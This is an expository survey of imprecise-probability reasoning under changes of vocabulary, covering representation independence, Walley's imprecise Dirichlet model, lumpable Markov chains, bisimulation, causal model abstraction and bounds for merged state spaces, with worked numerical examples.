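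They model a change of vocabulary as an embedding, which maps the events of one space to events of another and preserves "or" and "not". An embedding is faithful if one event implies another after the change exactly when it did before. This excludes changes that add information. If an agent translated both "red" and "round" as "red", then "red but not round" would become impossible, even though the agent had learned nothing that rules it out. On finite spaces, a faithful embedding is a refinement. The bird example fits the definition once the agent deletes the impossible state "flying bird but not a bird".

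A procedure is representation independent if it draws corresponding conclusions before and after every faithful embedding. Robustness is a stricter condition. A procedure is robust if its conclusions about one state space stay the same when we add premises relating that space to another, as long as the new premises don't exclude any measure on the first space that the agent's premises allowed.

Halpern and Koller prove (Theorem 3.4) that every robust procedure is essentially entailment, given mild assumptions about which premises it accepts. Such a procedure can differ from entailment only by excluding the endpoints of an interval that the premises imply.

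An example with ten objects shows why. Suppose a procedure narrowed an interval by concluding, from the premise that an object's probability of being colourful is between 0.2 and 0.8, that the probability is below 0.6. Now take ten such objects and add the premise that exactly seven are colourful. Each object's probability could still be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, because the other nine probabilities can bring the total to 7. A robust procedure must therefore still conclude that each probability is below 0.6. The ten probabilities would then add up to less than 6, but the new premise requires them to add up to 7.

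The example also suggests that robustness is too strong a requirement. A sensible reasoner who learned that seven of the ten objects were colourful would move each probability towards 0.7, which would violate robustness. Halpern and Koller put more weight on representation independence, a weaker condition.

Their Theorem 4.11 shows that when the premises only declare certain events to be true, a representation-independent procedure is again essentially entailment. Unless the premises settle whether an event occurs, the most it can conclude is that the event's probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent with no premises gave "colourful" a probability of 1/2. It could translate "colourful" as "red" and "colourless" as "not red", so representation independence would require red to have probability 1/2 too. The same goes for blue and for green. But the agent could also translate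 "colourful" as "red or blue or green", which would need probability 1/2 even though its three mutually exclusive parts add up to 3/2. Even a lower bound of 0.01 leads to a contradiction if there are more than a hundred colours.

The theorem also applies to factual premises, such as "Ninety per cent of the birds in this wood fly", which is about birds and not about anyone's probabilities. A representation-independent procedure that starts from this premise can support almost no conclusion about whether a particular bird in the wood flies.

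The argument fails when the premises are themselves about probabilities, because translation then changes them. "Colourful has a probability of at least 1/4" becomes a premise about red under one translation and a premise about blue under another, so the conclusions no longer conflict. An earlier version of Halpern and Koller's paper overlooked this and claimed that any representation-independent procedure meeting a modest requirement to ignore irrelevant information had to be essentially entailment for every kind of premise. Jaeger showed that the claim was wrong. The corrected paper includes a simple procedure that is representation independent without being essentially entailment, though it is hard to imagine anyone wanting to reason with it. Given exactly the premise that some event has a probability of at least 1/4, the procedure concludes that the event's probability is at least 1/3,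 and in all other cases it follows entailment.

Theorem 4.16 shows that no representation-independent procedure assumes independence by default. A procedure does this if it treats two variables as independent whenever its premises concern only one of them. People want this assumption. Suppose an agent knows that a bird has a probability of at least 0.9 of flying, and then starts to sort birds by colour. Most people would assume that colour makes no difference, but entailment allows no useful conclusion about red birds.

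Suppose an agent knows that a coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, and knows nothing about whether some object is colourful. By default, it treats the coin and the colour as independent, so "heads and colourful" is as probable as "tails and colourful", and "heads and colourless" is as probable as "tails and colourless". The agent could also describe the same four combinations using the coin and a new word, "matching", which covers "heads and colourful" and "tails and colourless". Its premise about the coin is the same, so it must also treat the coin and matching as independent, which makes "heads and colourful" as probable as "tails and colourless". All four combinations must therefore have probability 1/4, which gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2. The agent can now split the colours as before and reach the same contradiction.

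### Invariance under reasonable changes

As a compromise, Halpern and Koller propose that an agent should have to reach the same conclusions in two vocabularies only if both are reasonable. They would let the agent refine "colourful" into "red or blue or green", but not translate "red" as "sparrow".

In their construction, each state space has a set of prior measures. When the agent receives a premise, it replaces each prior *P* with the closest measure *Q* that satisfies the premise. Closeness here is relative entropy,

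sum over *x* of *Q*(*x*) × log(*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)),

and for factual premises the method reduces to ordinary conditioning. The resulting procedure is invariant under a faithful embedding exactly when the priors on the two spaces correspond. This means that every prior on either space agrees with some prior on the other about all the events that both spaces can express. If the priors correspond at the start, they still correspond after every update.

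The agent therefore chooses its invariances by choosing its priors. Using every measure as a prior gives entailment, which is invariant under all faithful embeddings. Using only the uniform prior gives maximum entropy, which is invariant under splits that divide every state into the same number of parts. The agent can also use all the measures that make separate variables, such as colour and size, independent. It then assumes independence by default, and its conclusions survive any change that keeps the words for each variable apart. For example, it can split colours into shades, but it can't adopt the word "matching", which combines a coin with a colour.

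This compromise offers little support for filling cells with definite weights. The independent priors in the third option include every possible probability for "colourful", so the agent still has no opinion about how a cell divides. The agent also has to decide which vocabularies are reasonable before it can use the method.

### Ignorance of a symmetry and knowledge of one

De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of Models versus Models of Symmetry*, argue that the principle of indifference confuses indifference with indecision. Suppose an agent knows nothing about one coin, which might be fair, loaded or two-headed, and knows that a second coin is perfectly symmetrical. In both cases, the agent's beliefs should stay the same if heads and tails swap names. A single probability measure meets this condition only if it gives heads a probability of 1/2, so it represents both coins alike.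 Yet the agent is indifferent between heads and tails on the symmetrical coin, and undecided between them on the unknown one. Adding a cent to the prize for heads is enough to settle the choice for an indifferent agent, but not for an undecided one.

A credal set can distinguish symmetry in an agent's beliefs from the belief that a coin is symmetrical. De Cooman and Miranda use weak invariance for the first, which means that swapping heads and tails turns each measure in the set into a measure that is also in the set. They use strong invariance for the second, which means that the swap leaves every measure unchanged. The set of all measures on heads and tails is weakly but not strongly invariant, and the set containing only the even measure is both. On their account, an agent that divides a cell's probability equally among its parts because it knows nothing about them has mistaken weak invariance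 for strong invariance.

They also prove that only the vacuous set is weakly invariant under every transformation of the state space. The vacuous set brings back belief inertia, which Bradley and Walley both think is the right outcome for complete ignorance. A vacuous set over sequences of coin tosses includes measures on which one head makes a second very unlikely, and an agent that cannot rule those out has no basis for learning from the tosses. Usually, though, an agent knows more, and may know that the tosses are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference.

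### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

Knowing that the tosses are exchangeable is not enough to prevent inertia. Bradley considers priors that have a starting probability of heads, *γ*, and a stubbornness, *λ*. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, such a prior gives heads on the next toss a probability of

(*h* + *λγ*)/(*n* + *λ*),

as though the agent had already seen *λ* tosses, a fraction *γ* of them heads. Under any one such prior, the agent's probability converges to the coin's true chance of heads. With the set of all such priors, its interval never narrows, because *λ* has no upper limit. After 100 heads in 100 tosses, the prior with *γ* = 0.01 and *λ* = 1,000,000 still gives heads a probability of about 0.01. Several philosophers have proposed excluding priors that start near 0 or 1. Vallinder pointed out that this would not cure the inertia, since stubborn priors with moderate starting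 points hardly move either.

Peter Walley's solution was to limit the stubbornness and leave the starting point free. His imprecise Dirichlet model, which he published in 1996, takes its name from a standard family of priors for the chances of several categories. The agent chooses a number *s*, which acts as a total of imaginary earlier draws, and allows every way of dividing them among the categories. If *m* of *n* real draws fell in a category, the probability that the next one does lies between

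*m*/(*n* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*).

Before the first draw, the interval runs from 0 to 1. With *s* = 2, it runs from 4/12 to 6/12 after 4 reds in 10 draws, and from about 0.39 to 0.41 after 40 reds in 100.

A single uniform Dirichlet prior, which treats all combinations of chances as equally likely, gives each category one imaginary draw. The total number of imaginary draws therefore grows with the number of categories, and the prediction changes with it. In Walley's model, the total stays at *s* regardless of the number of categories.

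| Probability of red after 4 reds in 10 draws | Two categories | Four categories | Twenty categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Dirichlet prior | 5/12 | 5/14 | 5/30 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, *s* = 2 | 4/12 to 6/12 | 4/12 to 6/12 | 4/12 to 6/12 |

Merging categories also leaves the model's predictions alone. Suppose the ten draws included 4 reds and 3 greens. If the agent had recorded both as "red or green", it would have 7 such draws and an interval from 7/12 to 9/12. If it recorded them separately, the result is the same, because red and green together can receive anything from none to all of the 2 imaginary draws. (Adding the two upper probabilities, 6/12 and 5/12, would give too much, since red and green cannot each receive both.)

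The model is most useful after a split. Suppose an agent recorded its first ten draws only as 7 colourful and 3 colourless, and now distinguishes red from blue. If it conditions every prior in the model on those records, the probability of red runs from 0 to 9/12, as it would under the pullback. If the next ten draws are 4 red, 3 blue and 3 colourless, the interval for red narrows to between about 0.32 and 0.48. So the agent can start with no opinion about how a cell divides and still form one from evidence, which it could not do with a vacuous set.

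### Representation insensitivity

Walley stated the general principle, representation invariance, in the same work. The price of a gamble should not depend on whether the agent records its observations in fine or merged categories, provided the gamble pays the same throughout each merged category. De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur (2007), in *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability*, call this pooling invariance and add two conditions. First, the agent's predictions should not depend on the names of its categories. Second, because the agent starts out ignorant, its predictions should stay the same if two categories swap places along with their observations and pay-offs. Rules that meet all three conditions are representation insensitive.

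They illustrate the problem with an urn, asking whether the next ball will be red or green. One agent's categories are "red", "green", "blue" and "any other colour". Another's are "red or green", "blue", "yellow" and "any other colour". Before any draws, Carnap's rules give each category equal weight, so "red or green" has a probability of 1/2 for the first agent and 1/4 for the second. No rule that assigns a single probability measure to each list of categories can avoid such conflicts, because ignorance about the categories makes their probabilities equal, and merging two of them makes the probabilities unequal.

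Many sets of measures can avoid them. The vacuous set does so trivially. De Cooman and colleagues also consider rules that mix observed frequencies with a vacuous set. The imprecise Dirichlet model is such a mixture, since its lower expectation for a gamble is

[*n* × (average pay-off over the draws so far) + *s* × (smallest pay-off)]/(*n* + *s*).

Within this family, only Walley's model also satisfies specificity. An agent with this property can discard its colourless draws when comparing red with blue among the coloured objects and still get the same answer.

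Researchers conjectured that Walley's model was the only representation-insensitive rule with this property, or at least the most cautious one. De Cooman, De Bock and Diniz (2015), in *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities*, disproved both versions by constructing infinitely many others. An agent that wants its predictions not to depend on its categories therefore still has many rules to choose from. They also found that the original model lacks specificity for predictions about several future draws, and they repaired it without changing its predictions about the next draw. Those next-draw predictions are the most cautious possible if the agent accepts a further technical condition that they call concave surprise.

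Bradley uses these results to compare three aims. He thinks rational beliefs should be coherent, allow learning, and not depend on irrelevant features of how someone describes the situation. He proposes giving up de Finetti's demand for a single buying and selling price in favor of Walley's weaker form of coherence, which still protects the agent from a sure loss.

| Beliefs about the next draw | One price for buying and selling | Learning from direct observation | Independence of the list of categories |
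|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Dirichlet prior | yes | yes | no |
| Vacuous set | no | no | yes |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model | no | yes | yes |

### The choice of *s*

The evidence does not determine *s*, and the choice matters when data are scarce. After 4 reds in 10 draws, *s* = 1 gives an interval from 4/11 to 5/11, and *s* = 10 gives one from 4/20 to 14/20. Castro and Hart argue that this creates a dilemma for anyone who adopted sets of measures to avoid arbitrary choices, because excluding stubborn priors is arbitrary but keeping them all prevents learning. Bradley replies that *s* expresses how much epistemic risk an agent is willing to take, and that rationality need not require a single value.

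That reply is reasonable, but it implies that the agent starts with more than ignorance. The value of *s* also commits the agent to opinions about sequences. With *s* = 2 and two categories, the probability that the next draw is colourful can take any value, but the probability that the next two draws differ is at most 1/3. The agent is therefore fairly confident that its first two draws will match, even though it claims to know nothing about the urn.

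Other models also require assumptions. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) extends Walley's approach to a nonparametric setting, where the agent does not have to choose a finite list of categories. Like Walley's model, it starts from prior ignorance, allows learning, and requires the agent to choose one positive number. *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) uses Coolen and Augustin's model for categorical data as an alternative to Walley's.

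### Learning from fallible observations

Walley's model has a more serious weakness when observations are unreliable. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) studies agents that have to infer an object's true category from signs that can be wrong. It proves that if their priors allow every probability from 0 to 1 for a future series of categories, their posteriors do too, however much of this evidence they collect.

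Some priors in Walley's model make it almost certain that the urn contains hardly any red objects. If the agent sees a red object for itself, those priors have to change, because an urn with no red objects could not have produced it. But if a witness who is right nine times out of ten reports "red", the report might be a mistake. However many such reports arrive, some priors in the set made red objects so improbable at the start that the reports are still best explained as errors. The lower probability of red therefore stays at 0, for a different reason than the stubbornness that Walley removed. The same happens with an error rate of one in a million, and few real observations are more reliable than that.

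Excluding priors near 0 or 1 does help here, unlike in the earlier case. If the agent required every category to have a starting probability of at least 0.01, for example, fallible reports would move its beliefs. But the minimum starting probability for "red or green" would be 0.02 if the agent listed red and green separately and 0.01 if it listed them as one category, so its beliefs would again depend on how it had drawn up the list.

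## The view that only states that behave alike should be merged

An agent loses nothing by merging red and blue if every gamble it meets pays the same on both, but this concerns beliefs about a single moment. If the object can change colour, the agent also has to forecast, and a red object may have a different future from a blue one. On the strictest view of merging, an agent may put two states in one cell only if its coarse model then predicts exactly what the fine model predicts about the cells. Researchers who study Markov chains, decision processes and causal models all express this by requiring that moving forward and then merging give the same result as merging and then moving forward.

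Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, write the demand as

π(φ(*x*)) = ψ(π(*x*)),

where φ moves the fine state forward in time, π merges fine states into coarse ones, and ψ moves the coarse state forward. If some ψ satisfies the equation for every fine state *x*, the agent can forget the fine states and run the coarse model alone.

### Markov chains

In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out that this is a property of the model rather than of the system it describes, since an agent can often restore it by adding detail to its states. Merging states removes detail, so it can destroy the property.

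Suppose the object in the three-colour example changes at each step with these probabilities:

| From | To red | To blue | To colourless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Blue | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Colourless | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Red and blue objects behave differently, but both become colourless with probability 0.2. The coarse chain therefore moves from colourful to colourless with probability 0.2, and from colourless to colourful with probability 0.4.

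The ends of the agent's credal set assign (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to red, blue and colourless. One step later these become (0.38, 0.30, 0.32) and (0.46, 0.22, 0.32), and merging red and blue into colourful gives a probability of 0.68 in both cases. If the agent merges first, colourful starts at 0.7, and the coarse chain gives the same result after one step, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68.

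The general condition is strong lumpability, which John Kemeny and Laurie Snell introduced. Watanabe and Wolfer (2024), in *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices*, state it as follows. For any two states *x* and *x*′ in the same cell, and for every cell *C*,

sum over *y* in *C* of *P*(*x*, *y*) = sum over *y* in *C* of *P*(*x*′, *y*),

where *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of moving from *x* to *y*. The common value is the coarse chain's transition probability. It is enough to check the cells that the object might move to from its own, because the probability of staying is whatever remains.

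If a blue object instead turns red with probability 0.1, stays blue with 0.3 and becomes colourless with 0.6, the probability of colourless at the next step is 0.52 at one end of the credal set and 0.44 at the other. After merging, the agent has a precise probability of 0.7 for colourful, but it can't turn this into a precise forecast, because the imprecision about red versus blue that disappeared in the merge returns one step later.

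The coarse process's transition probabilities also depend on its history. If a colourful object is equally likely to be red or blue, the probability that it becomes colourless at the next step is 0.4. If it stays colourful, it is then twice as likely to be red as blue, and the probability that it becomes colourless at the following step falls to 1/3. So the agent would have to track how long the object has been colourful.

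*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) states the theorem that the coarse process is Markov for every starting distribution exactly when the chain is strongly lumpable. Without strong lumpability, the coarse process may still be Markov for some starting distribution, but this is little use to an agent with a credal set, who usually has to allow for many. Strong lumpability also preserves long-run behaviour. In the original chain, the object is red 1/2 of the time, blue 1/6 of the time and colourless 1/3 of the time. In the coarse chain, it is red or blue 2/3 of the time and colourless 1/3 of the time.

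Symmetry is the easiest way to meet the condition. Atay and colleagues use Kemeny and Snell's example of the weather in the Land of Oz, where the probability of sun the next day is 1/4 after either rain or snow. Swapping the names "rain" and "snow" leaves every transition probability unchanged, so the two can merge into "bad weather". But symmetry isn't necessary. In the table above, red objects keep their colour more often than blue ones, so the two aren't interchangeable, but the merge is still exact.

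### Decision processes

Merging all three states into one also satisfies lumpability. The resulting chain has a single state that always leads to itself, so its predictions are exact but useless. A sensible condition must therefore also preserve the differences that the agent cares about.

Kim Larsen and Arne Skou did this by attaching labels to states. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) defines a probabilistic bisimulation as a division of the states into cells where states in the same cell have the same label and the same probability of entering each cell. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same cell. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) notes that bisimilar states produce the same distribution over whole sequences of labels, so nobody who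 sees only the labels can tell them apart.

In a Markov decision process, the agent chooses an action at each step and receives a reward. Here a merge is exact if any two states *x* and *x*′ in a cell meet two requirements for every action *a*:

- the reward for *a* is the same in *x* as in *x*′;
- the total probability of entering each cell after *a* is the same from *x* as from *x*′.

These requirements protect the agent's choices as well as its forecasts. With one step left, the best available reward is the same in *x* and *x*′. With two steps left, each action brings the same immediate reward in both states and the same chance of reaching each cell, and every state in a cell has the same value from then on. The argument repeats for any number of steps, so a plan that is best in the coarse process is best in the fine one too. (Weaker conditions can preserve the best plan without preserving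 the whole model.)

Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. Five locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee give it 400 states. If its rewards depend only on coffee and mail, and tidiness has no effect on anything else, it can merge all five degrees of tidiness, leaving 80 states. If its user also rewards it for a tidy laboratory, it can no longer merge them, even though the world works as before.

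### Causal models

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable that computes its value from other variables and a noise term. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. In these models, "moving forward" means intervening and seeing what follows, so the agent needs a map for interventions as well as one for states.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, call these maps τ and ω. The map τ turns each setting of the fine variables into a setting of the coarse ones, and ω turns each allowed fine intervention into a coarse one. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine model if, for every allowed fine intervention *i*,

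the pushforward under τ of the fine distribution after *i* = the coarse distribution after ω(*i*).

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) describes this as the requirement that interventions and transformations commute. With a gas, for example, an agent must get the same answer whether it works out how heating changes the motion of every molecule and then computes the temperature and pressure, or reasons about temperature and pressure from the start.

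The map ω must meet two further requirements. Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one fine intervention, so that someone could carry it out. The map must also preserve order, meaning that if one fine intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its coarse counterpart must extend or be identical to the other's. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example in which the distributions match but ω does not preserve order. In that example, ω sends "do nothing" in the fine model to a real intervention in the coarse one, so the coarse model represents an untouched system as one that has been intervened on.

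One of their theorems covers averages. Suppose two heaters warm two rooms. Each unit of power in heater 1 raises room 1 by 3 degrees and room 2 by 1 degree, and each unit in heater 2 raises both rooms by 2 degrees. A unit of power in either heater adds 4 degrees across the two rooms, so the average temperature rises by 4 degrees for each unit of average power, however the power is split. A coarse model that keeps only average power and average temperature is therefore exact. If heater 2 raised each room by only 1 degree, an average power of 1 would raise the average temperature by 4 degrees if it all came from heater 1, but by 2 degrees if it all came from heater 2.

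The theorem allows interventions that set both heaters, but not ones that set heater 1 alone. Setting heater 1 alone would change the average power without setting it to a definite value, so it has no counterpart in the coarse model. An agent therefore can't tell whether a causal merge is exact until it has listed the interventions it might make.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformation is too easy to satisfy. If two unrelated models each put probability 1 on a single setting of their noise terms, and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing, then each model is an exact transformation of the other. They propose uniform transformations instead, which require that for every distribution over the fine model's noise terms, some distribution over the coarse model's noise terms makes the transformation exact. Because an agent with a credal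 set over the noise terms has not settled on one distribution, it has its own reason to want this, as it did with strong lumpability.

They also object to choosing ω freely. In one of their examples, *X*₂ copies *X*₁ in the first model, and the two variables are unconnected in the second. Interventions can only set *X*₁ in the first model, and can only set both variables to the same value in the second. With a suitable ω, each model counts as a uniform transformation of the other, although only the first contains a causal link.

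They fix this by deriving ω from τ. A fine intervention leaves certain fine states possible, and τ maps these to a set of coarse states. If some coarse intervention would leave exactly that set possible, ω maps the fine intervention to it. Otherwise, the fine intervention has no counterpart. A τ-abstraction uses this derived ω, and its τ must reach every coarse state. It also pairs each setting of the fine noise terms with a setting of the coarse noise terms that yields matching outcomes under every allowed intervention.

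In Beckers and Halpern's main example, 99 voters in three groups of 33 respond to two advertisements, and the coarse model keeps only each group's total and the winner. The derived map covers interventions on the advertisements and interventions that fix all the votes in a group. It does not cover fixing one person's vote, because this restricts the group's total without determining it. The coarse model is a constructive abstraction, in which each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of fine variables. Beckers and Halpern expect this kind of abstraction to be the most useful in practice.

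### The three conditions compared

| | Markov chain | Decision process | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving forward | one time step | one time step after an action | an intervention |
| What must match | the probability of entering each cell, from all states in a cell | the same, for every action, and the reward | the distribution over coarse outcomes, for all fine interventions with the same coarse counterpart |
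| What the agent must specify besides the cells | nothing | its actions and rewards | the allowed interventions |

All three conditions rule out merges that hide a difference with visible effects. They differ in which effects count, because the agent with a Markov chain only watches, while the other two can act. An agent that starts to act may have to split cells that were adequate when it only watched. For example, if a new action turned red objects colourless and left blue ones unchanged, the agent could no longer merge red and blue.

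### Sets of transition probabilities

An agent with imprecise beliefs may not know the transition probabilities. It then has, for each state, a credal set of distributions that the next state might follow. The natural extension of lumpability requires any two states *x* and *x*′ in the same cell to have the same set of coarse transition distributions, which means that their credal sets have the same pushforward under the map from states to cells.

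In *Compositional Reasoning for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Hashemi, Hermanns and Turrini (2016) treat two states as alike only if, for every distribution possible from one, some distribution with the same cell totals is possible from the other. To check this, they add up the interval bounds within each cell and compare the resulting sets. They pool all the available actions because they want to verify what a system could do under any choices. An agent that chooses its own actions needs a match for each action separately, and equal rewards.

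Suppose red and blue objects each become colourless with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and the agent has no opinion about how the remaining probability divides between red and blue. In the coarse model, a colourful object then becomes colourless with a probability in the same range.

This coarse model gives the correct lower expectations for gambles on the coarse state at any future step. One step ahead, the lower expectation of such a gamble is the same from red as from blue, because both have the same coarse distributions. It is therefore constant within each cell, so one step earlier the agent can treat it as another gamble on the coarse state. The agent can repeat this argument back to the present, where merging its initial credal set leaves the lower expectation unchanged.

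The agent does not need the stronger condition that every Markov chain compatible with its beliefs be lumpable, and in this example many are not. In one compatible chain, red objects become colourless with probability 0.1 and blue ones with probability 0.3. If any transition distribution the agent considers possible from red can be combined with any it considers possible from blue, all compatible chains are lumpable only if the coarse transition probabilities from colourful are precise. Otherwise, some compatible chain pairs a low value for red with a high value for blue.

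The weaker condition suffices because an imprecise Markov chain can include processes that are not Markov chains. *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains* (2021) defines one that includes every process whose next-step distribution lies in the set for the present state, even if the choice within that set varies with time or history. When the agent merges red and blue in the chain where they become colourless with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, the merged state's probability of becoming colourless varies with the object's history. But it is always a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.3, so the merged process belongs to the coarse set.

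The argument fails if the agent believes that one unknown chain governs the object throughout. *Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) uses the term "imprecise Markov chain" for a set of this sort. Suppose every red object that stays colourful turns blue. An object that starts red is then colourful after one step and colourless after two with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A coarse chain with a fixed probability *q* of becoming colourless gives this sequence a probability of (1 − *q*) × *q*, which is at most 0.21 when *q* is between 0.1 and 0.3. The coarse model would therefore exclude something the agent considers possible. Hashemi and colleagues let the choice vary at each step, partly because calculations with a single fixed choice are often intractable.

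### Why exact merges are rare

When the condition holds, merging introduces no error into forecasts about the cells, makes them no less precise, and can greatly reduce the number of states. In one of Atay and colleagues' models, people hold one of two opinions, and at each step one person either copies another or takes the opposite view. With 100 people there are 2^100 possible states. If every pair is equally likely to meet, the agent need only track how many people hold the first opinion, which takes 101 states. If the population consists of two communities of 50 that meet mostly among themselves, the agent needs a separate count for each community, which takes 51 × 51 = 2,601 states. As the pattern of contacts becomes more irregular, the agent can merge fewer states. Atay and colleagues conclude that exact coarse dynamics are rare in models of this kind, and Erreygers and De Bock (2018),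 in *Computing Inferences for Large-Scale Continuous-Time Markov Chains by Combining Lumping with Imprecision*, call the conditions for them "very stringent".

Even where the condition holds, a tiny change can break it. If blue objects became colourless with probability 0.2001 instead of 0.2, the agent could no longer merge red and blue. An agent that estimates these probabilities from data will almost never find two that are exactly equal. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) describes the same problem in decision processes, where slight differences in rewards or transitions can produce a very different set of cells.

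A common response is to measure how far two states are from being bisimilar. For labelled chains, the agent imagines running the process from both states at once and coordinates the random moves to keep the labels the same for as long as possible. The distance is the probability that the labels eventually differ. In the original table, suppose blue objects became colourless with probability 0.21 and stayed blue with probability 0.49. At each step, the two runs could meet in the same state with probability 0.6, remain red and blue with probability 0.39, or show different labels with probability 0.01. The distance is 0.01/0.61, or about 0.016, so treating red and blue alike would be a small mistake.

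A small change in the probabilities can cause a large change in distance. Fatmi and colleagues compare a coin that always lands heads with one that lands tails with probability ε and is tossed until it does. If ε is 0, the two are bisimilar. If ε is positive, however small, the second coin will eventually land tails and the first never will, so the distance jumps from 0 to 1. The same jump occurs between a fair coin and a slightly biased one if both are tossed for ever.

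Fatmi and colleagues call two states robustly bisimilar if the side-by-side runs can be made certain to reach the same state without ever showing different labels. Red and blue in the original table pass this test, but the coins do not. In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) proved that bisimilar states stay close under all sufficiently small changes in the transition probabilities exactly when they are robustly bisimilar. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for checking how any pair of states responds to such changes. This lets an agent with estimated probabilities identify dangerous merges. Even the safe merges may be inexact, since a small change in the probabilities may leave a small distance between the states.

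The merging condition is still fragile when the agent uses credal sets. Red and blue could merge in the earlier example because both had the range 0.1 to 0.3. If the agent had watched more blue objects than red ones, it might have 0.1 to 0.3 for red and 0.15 to 0.25 for blue, and the condition would fail even if the true probabilities were equal. The agent could widen the range for blue to match, but its coarse model would then be less precise than its evidence allows.

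## The view that states may be merged if the belief set is widened

Exact merges are rare, so some researchers drop the requirement that merged states behave alike. On this view, an agent may merge any states, as long as it widens its credal set to cover every way those states could behave.

Many people who work this way know the fine process exactly and merge states only because there are too many to compute with. Their credal sets reflect the information lost in merging rather than a lack of evidence. The wider set is less precise, by an amount that depends heavily on how they build it.

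### A set that is certain to contain the truth

Take the earlier chain in which blue objects fade faster than red ones, so that no exact merge is possible:

| From | To red | To blue | To colourless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Blue | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Colourless | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

After the merge, the probability that a colourful object becomes colourless depends on the object's history, but it is always a weighted average of 0.2 and 0.6. To find the exact weights, the agent would have to run the fine chain, which it wanted to avoid. It can instead use the imprecise chain that allows any probability in that range at each step. This chain is certain to include the true merged process.

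The argument works for any merge. Let *g* be a gamble on the coarse states. Each fine state in a cell gives *g* an expected value one step ahead, and the true expected value, given the cell and the history, is a weighted average of these values. A weighted average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, so the agent can safely use that value as the cell's lower expectation. In effect, the agent merges its states and then splits them again using the pullback at every step.

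An agent that was already unsure of the fine-grained process can widen its set twice. In *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty*, Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2022) divide a continuous space into regions and compute intervals that contain the resulting error. They then widen the result again because they know the distribution of the noise only approximately.

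### Bounds for chains in continuous time

Erreygers and De Bock work with chains that can change state at any moment. A matrix *Q* gives the rates of change. Over a short time Δ, an object in state *x* moves to another state *y* with probability of about Δ × *Q*(*x*, *y*). The entry *Q*(*x*, *x*) is minus the total rate of leaving *x*, so each row adds up to zero. For an object in *x*, the expected value of a coarse gamble *g* then changes at the rate

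sum over cells *C* of *g*(*C*) × (sum over *y* in *C* of *Q*(*x*, *y*)).

If the agent knows only that the object is in cell *D*, the true rate is a weighted average of these rates over the states in *D*. Taking the smallest one gives Erreygers and De Bock's lower transition rate operator, *L*:

(*Lg*)(*D*) = min over *x* in *D* of [sum over cells *C* of *g*(*C*) × (sum over *y* in *C* of *Q*(*x*, *y*))].

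Suppose the off-diagonal numbers in the table are rates per hour, and *g* is a ticket that pays 1 if the object is colourless. Then (*Lg*)(colourful) is 0.2, the smaller of the rates at which red and blue objects become colourless. (*Lg*)(colourless) is −0.4, because colourless objects gain a colour at a total rate of 0.4.

To look ahead by a time *t*, the agent divides *t* into *n* short steps. At each step it replaces the current *g* with *g* + (*t*/*n*) × *Lg*, and it lets *n* grow until the answer settles. Erreygers and De Bock's first theorem concerns gambles that pay the same throughout each cell. It states that the fine chain's expected value at time *t* is at least the average of the settled values, weighted by the initial probabilities of the cells. For an upper bound, the agent does the same with −*g* and reverses the sign of the answer. A colourful object, for instance, is colourless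 an hour later with a probability between about 0.15 and 0.38. (The theorem assumes that the chain can get from any state to any other and that every state has a positive initial probability.)

Their second theorem bounds long-run averages. The agent picks a step length δ small enough that δ times the fastest rate of leaving any state is less than 1, then repeatedly replaces *g* with *g* + δ × *Lg*. After any number of rounds, the smallest value of the current *g* over the cells is a lower bound on the long-run expected value of the original *g*. More rounds never make the bound worse. With δ = 0.5, the lower bound on the share of time the object spends colourless is 0.1 after one round and 0.17 after two, and it approaches 1/3. The upper bound is 0.8 after one round and 0.7 after two, and it approaches 0.6. The true share is 5/12, or about 0.42, so even the method's best bounds are rather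 loose here.

They are much tighter in the test that Erreygers and De Bock report, on a queueing network with one server in series with several parallel servers:

| | Exact value | Erreygers and De Bock | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean queue length | 1.2734 | 1.2664 to 1.2802 | 1.2507 to 1.3859 |
| Throughput | 0.9828 | 0.9826 to 0.9831 | 0.9676 to 0.9835 |

The earlier method, by Franceschinis and Muntz, gives a range for queue length that is nearly ten times as wide. Peter Buchholz later improved it, but Erreygers and De Bock could not compare their results with his, because his published parameters did not match the values he reported. They also found that a smaller δ usually gives tighter bounds but needs more rounds.

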